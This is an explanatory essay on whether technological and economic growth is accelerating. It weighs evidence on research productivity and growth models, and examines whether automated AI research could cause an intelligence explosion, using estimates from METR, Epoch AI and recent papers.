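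Technology can keep advancing while research productivity falls. Chips kept improving exponentially because companies kept hiring more researchers. But falling productivity weakens the feedback that a singularity requires. In Jones's equation for new technology, the economy-wide estimate corresponds to a θ of about −2, roughly the value at which Kremer's model no longer produces a singularity. For chips alone, θ is about 0.8, so existing technology helps much more with the next advance. These estimates come from recent American data and may not apply to earlier centuries.

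Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, studies total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he gives these averages for the United States:

| Period | Growth in total factor productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

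Gordon argues that electricity, the combustion engine and modern sanitation changed life in ways that can happen only once. Computers and the internet brought a revival that lasted just ten years. Some economists reply that official figures miss the value of free digital services. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago calculated that the slowdown after 2004 had cost the American economy about $2.7 trillion a year by 2015, much more than most estimates of the missing value.

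The figures are strong evidence against a rate of progress that doubles every decade, at least where technology is most advanced. World output can grow faster than productivity in the most advanced economies because poorer countries adopt existing technology, as China has done. American output per hour rose by more than 2.5% in 2024, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But it also rose quickly in 2009 and 2010 before slowing again, so one or two years of fast growth can't establish a new trend.

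Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in citations. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023) covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the works it built on. The index for each paper is

(a − b)/(a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, b the number that cite both it and its references, and c the number that cite only its references. It ranges from −1 to 1. Over the five years after publication, the average fell by between 92% and 100% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. For patents, it fell by between 79% and 92% from 1980 to 2010.

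Researchers dispute the size of this decline. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that it comes mainly from papers whose references are missing from the database. Such a paper automatically scores 1 if anyone cites it, and these gaps are more common in older records. Other critics point out that reference lists have become longer, which makes later authors more likely to cite a paper together with its predecessors. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains after removing papers without references.

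Even in the original study, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total grew enormously. That fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that each advance takes more effort, but it doesn't show that important advances have become rarer.

### Fields that sped up

Some technologies improved faster after the 1970s than before. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome since 2001.

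| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | $95 million | $7 million | 20 months |
| 2007–2015 | $7 million | $1,200 | 8 months |
| 2015–2022 | $1,200 | $500 | About 5 years |

An observer could have cited sequencing as evidence of explosive progress in 2015 and of an S-curve in 2022. Solar panel prices also began to fall faster. They halved about every six years between the mid-1970s and 2010, then about every three years over the next decade, for a total fall of about 90% in that decade. Kurzweil's price-performance figures show that computing also kept growing rapidly.

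These examples show that not every field has slowed, but they don't establish a general acceleration. Productivity statistics weight each industry by its size in the economy, so a thousandfold fall in the cost of sequencing has little effect on the total if people spend most of their money on housing, care and other services that improve slowly. This weighting is useful for claims about society as a whole because it prevents a few spectacular technologies from being treated as typical. It can also hide an important technology in its early years, before people have found many uses for it.

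### Complexity without a measure

There is good evidence that growth has slowed in world population and in productivity in the most advanced economies. Korotayev and Modis make a broader claim about complexity, which nobody has measured directly. LePoire says that complexity has no general definition for interacting systems. Many researchers use energy flow as a substitute, but he points out that the human brain, one of the most complex objects known, runs on only about 20 watts.

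Modis likewise calls his milestones a rough indicator and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse. He turns to physics for theoretical support. A cup of coffee with cream is easy to describe when the cream first sits on top and when the two have mixed completely. Complexity is greatest in between, while the cream forms swirls. Entropy, or disorder, rises throughout. Modis treats complexity as the rate at which entropy rises, so an S-curve in entropy gives a bell-shaped curve in complexity.

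The comparison with coffee applies best to a closed system. The Earth receives energy from the Sun and gives off heat, so its complexity need not follow the same path. Even if complexity must eventually fall, we can't tell from physics when it will. Modis himself notes that the Sun has fuel for another five billion years. A peak "around the middle" of such a process could come millions of years from now, so the argument gives no reason to expect one this century.

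## Whether AI could restart the acceleration

Hyperbolic population growth ended when better technology stopped producing more people, but AI might do the inventing that those extra people would have done. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises a 2021 account of this idea by the researcher Tom Davidson. In the old feedback loop, new ideas led to more people, who produced more ideas. AI systems would take the place of people in the new loop.

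The supply of such inventors could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, although the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and an AI system produces about 500,000 in a day's worth of research work. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power than today's.

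### When more researchers outweigh harder ideas

Extra researchers speed up progress only if ideas don't become harder to find even faster. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the condition from a version of Jones's equation for new ideas:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β).

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (not the land share in Kremer's model) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

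With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above 0 makes the growth rate fall. Now suppose AI systems do all the research. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them, so L = CA, where C is computing power. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

Growth is faster than exponential when the exponent of A is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

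The table shows a case on each side of the threshold. In both, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of AI training. The left column uses a θ of −2, which corresponds to a β of 3, the figure for the American economy in Bloom and colleagues' study of research productivity. The right column averages Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three branches of AI research, which Chan and colleagues use in their projection.

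| | Ideas get harder quickly | Ideas get harder slowly |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 | 1.40 |
| β | 3 | 1.01 |
| r | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| First four doublings | 4.5, 18, 72 and 288 months | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months |
| Total time | 32 years | About 1 year |

On the left, automation brings a burst of progress that soon fades. On the right, AI software is improving ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the formula becomes infinite after about 19. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 before then as AI approaches physical limits, but they can't say how much progress would come first.

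The estimates of r are too uncertain to show which column is closer to the truth. The central values for the three branches lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published in each field, a rough measure of the work behind an advance. Computing power also grew rapidly in those years, so some of the gains they credit to better software may have depended on bigger computers, which would make r too high. Leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training would make r too low.

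The average λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord follows Jones in assuming that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

The derivation also assumes that a more capable AI researcher is equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the research that a given amount of computing power produces, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If one excellent researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, more copies of today's systems might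 add little, while more capable systems could add much more than the formula assumes.

### Bottlenecks and the time each round takes

Research also needs experiments, data and, for now, people. If people still have to do a tenth of the work on each advance, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist Benjamin Jones for this kind of argument. As long as AI can't do every step, each further increase in computing power adds less to research.

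They also describe how progress could speed up and then stall. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double, because the other process will still use half the original amount. AI is likely to help most on tasks where it can check results quickly, such as making existing code run faster, and some of that work may be close to its limit.

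Computing power for experiments could be the most serious bottleneck. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that better software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must, because small experiments sometimes predict what will work in large models, but some methods show their full value only in large models.

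Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reply in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that critics who point to bottlenecks rarely calculate how much acceleration those bottlenecks would still allow. This is a fair complaint. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, research could become at most ten times as fast, but if they had to do only a hundredth, it could become a hundred times as fast. Bottlenecks are therefore a much stronger argument against infinite growth than against a period of very fast growth.

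Ord adds a limit that smooth growth equations leave out. Each round of self-improvement takes time, which he calls the generation time, because someone or something has to design, train and test the next system. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, there is no singularity, for the same reason that Bellina and colleagues found none in growth by fixed steps. Growth could still be extraordinarily fast. If capability started at 2 and was squared every month, it would pass four billion in five months.

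The rounds of improvement produce a singularity only if they shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, as the phases do in Panov's series. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers and then run on the faster machines. The next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

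Growth in steps makes little difference to population, because births happen all the time. It matters more for AI, because the largest training runs can take three months or longer. In the right-hand column of the table, the third doubling already takes less than three months. Developers can improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, and more efficient software shortens training, but Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore treats faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal form of an intelligence explosion.

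### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". He takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and he argues that its defenders carry the burden of proof because the claim is extraordinary.

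One argument he criticizes is David Chalmers's claim that a more intelligent system can design a proportionally better successor. If every system is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows without limit. But if the improvements shrink to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. So a machine's ability to improve itself is not enough to show whether its intelligence will grow without limit.

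Thorstad expects the gains to shrink, partly because new ideas get harder to find and progress runs into bottlenecks and physical limits. He also points out that huge increases in computing power have often brought much smaller improvements in performance. In chess, for example, programs' ratings rose only roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

Whether the chess example shows linear or exponential growth depends on the scale, however. A lead of 400 rating points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard for either side to say whether it grows linearly, exponentially or faster.

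The estimates of r are the most direct answer to Thorstad's demand for evidence, because they measure how research effort has translated into progress. They make an explosion plausible, but their ranges are too wide to meet his burden of proof. Erdil and Besiroglu's complaint applies to his arguments about physical limits as well as bottlenecks, since a limit prevents an explosion only if AI reaches it early. Thorstad's arguments are therefore better reasons to be unsure of the hypothesis than to rule it out.

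### Is AI progress faster than exponential?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

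The shorter doubling time could be part of a hyperbola or a single switch from one exponential to a faster one, and a short series of measurements does little to distinguish the two. In METR's January measurements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. All the curves in the table pass through both points. The hyperbolas have the form H = C/(t* − t)^q, where H is the horizon. These calculations are not METR's.

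| Curve | Horizon in early February 2026 | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 8 hours | None |
| Hyperbola with q = 5 | 9 hours | October 2027 |
| Hyperbola with q = 2 | 13 hours | June 2026 |
| Hyperbola with q = 1 | Already infinite | January 2026 |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That rules out the simple hyperbola. Of the remaining curves, the one that became infinite in June is the closest. But a single measurement can't settle the question, particularly after a correction as large as 20%. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks has too few long ones. Even the exponential curve passes 16 hours in May 2026, so the measurements become unreliable just as the forecasts start to differ widely.

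Starting the series earlier doesn't solve the problem. As with Hanson's growth modes, a slow exponential followed by a fast one can fit better than a hyperbola just because it has more adjustable parameters. To tell them apart, researchers need to check whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) later put it at about four months, which is longer than the earlier figure of 89 days and gives no sign of further shortening.

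Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In Epoch's September 2026 figures, the rate since September 2024 is 14 points a year. The score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power used for training, so a straight line on the index is comparable to exponential growth. The index shows one acceleration in 2024 and roughly steady progress since. Under hyperbolic growth it would have kept rising faster, though two years may be too short to detect this.

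*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), which is partly a joke, tries to calculate a singularity date by fitting hyperbolas to five measures of AI, including test scores, the price of running models and the share of code that AI writes. For each measure, the author looks for a date that gives a better fit than earlier or later ones. Only the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI has such a date, a Tuesday in 2034. A straight line fits the other four best, which is what a hyperbola becomes as its singularity moves infinitely far into the future.

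As the essay explains, if an analyst fits a hyperbola to data with no clear bend, the best-fitting date is the latest one the analyst is willing to consider. When a reader found errors in three test scores, correcting them didn't change the date, because the scores had never influenced it. But the straight lines are weak evidence against acceleration, because the test scores can't go above 100%, the author took the logarithm of the prices before fitting, and the share of code had only two data points.

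### How strong the feedback is now

AI companies report that their systems do a rapidly growing share of their research. Anthropic, cited by Chan and colleagues, estimates that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also estimates that the share of its research and development that AI carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the second estimate.

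These figures measure AI's share of the work, not how much AI speeds it up. If AI writes code that engineers would otherwise have written, its share can rise sharply while progress speeds up only a little. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch's index also rose at a steady pace while AI companies were tripling their staff and computing power roughly every year, so sustaining the same rate of improvement took much more effort.

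Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the feedback could sustain an acceleration without more staff or computing power. They multiply three numbers:

- the growth in software efficiency divided by the growth in research effort;
- the proportional increase in research effort that one more point on Epoch's index brings;
- the number of points that AI gains for a given proportional increase in software efficiency.

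Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. The first number is the same ratio as r, and they put it at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, so progress accelerates only if the second is above 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

To estimate the actual gain, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no proven benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the feedback is still too weak. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the gain would be about 4% per point.

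The result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it in their formula would roughly double the first number and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a real gain of 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the first number is lower and the threshold higher.

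Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and think the gain per point is rising. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not reached the threshold but expect newer systems to be close to it. They project a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half, starting only once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider today's partly automated research, so both papers can be right.

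Forecasts also need to distinguish automating AI development from accelerating it. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In METR's August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective computing power (hardware combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029. AI could automate its own development without progress speeding up that much if each new improvement were correspondingly harder to find.

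### From AI research to the economy

An acceleration in AI research would not necessarily spread to the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI can learn quickly from tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, while advances in biology or manufacturing may depend on slow experiments and new factories. A singularity in output like the one in Roodman's projections would require the broad abilities as well.

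Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, says the crucial question is how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, such as labour. Suppose the economy uses machines and workers equally, and the number of machines grows 10,000-fold while the workforce stays the same. The effect on output depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between them is above or below 1. If machines are poor substitutes for workers, with an elasticity of 0.5, output only doubles. If they are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, output grows about 2,500-fold.

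Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy is approaching a singularity. They include faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to owners of capital, and a rising share of capital made up of computers and software. He concluded that the singularity was not near and kept that conclusion in the 2021 version of the paper.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's tests every month. The researchers kept three of his six signs and added others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. They dropped one sign, capital per unit of output, because Nordhaus expected it to rise and they think it would eventually fall as each machine became able to produce more.

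In July 2026, two of their twelve indicators gave "strong evidence" of a transformation, four gave "mild evidence" and six were neutral. The neutral ones included growth in output and productivity, where an explosion would eventually have to appear. Interest rates should rise before that growth does, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, but rates were only somewhat high. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

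Even the two results rated strong are weaker evidence than that rating suggests. They are the share of income going to capital and the share of business assets made up of software and research, both of which have been rising for decades. The lab compares recent values with the level around 2010, so an indicator can count as strong evidence just by continuing an old trend. The researchers chose this method because they regard a persistent trend as a sign of transformation, but it can't show that AI has caused a break in the trend.

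Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as roughly ten times the rate typical of today's most advanced economies, or 20% a year or more. After reviewing a dozen arguments for and against it, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at "about even". They warn against much confidence in that figure because it relies on economic models that nobody has tested at growth rates close to these.
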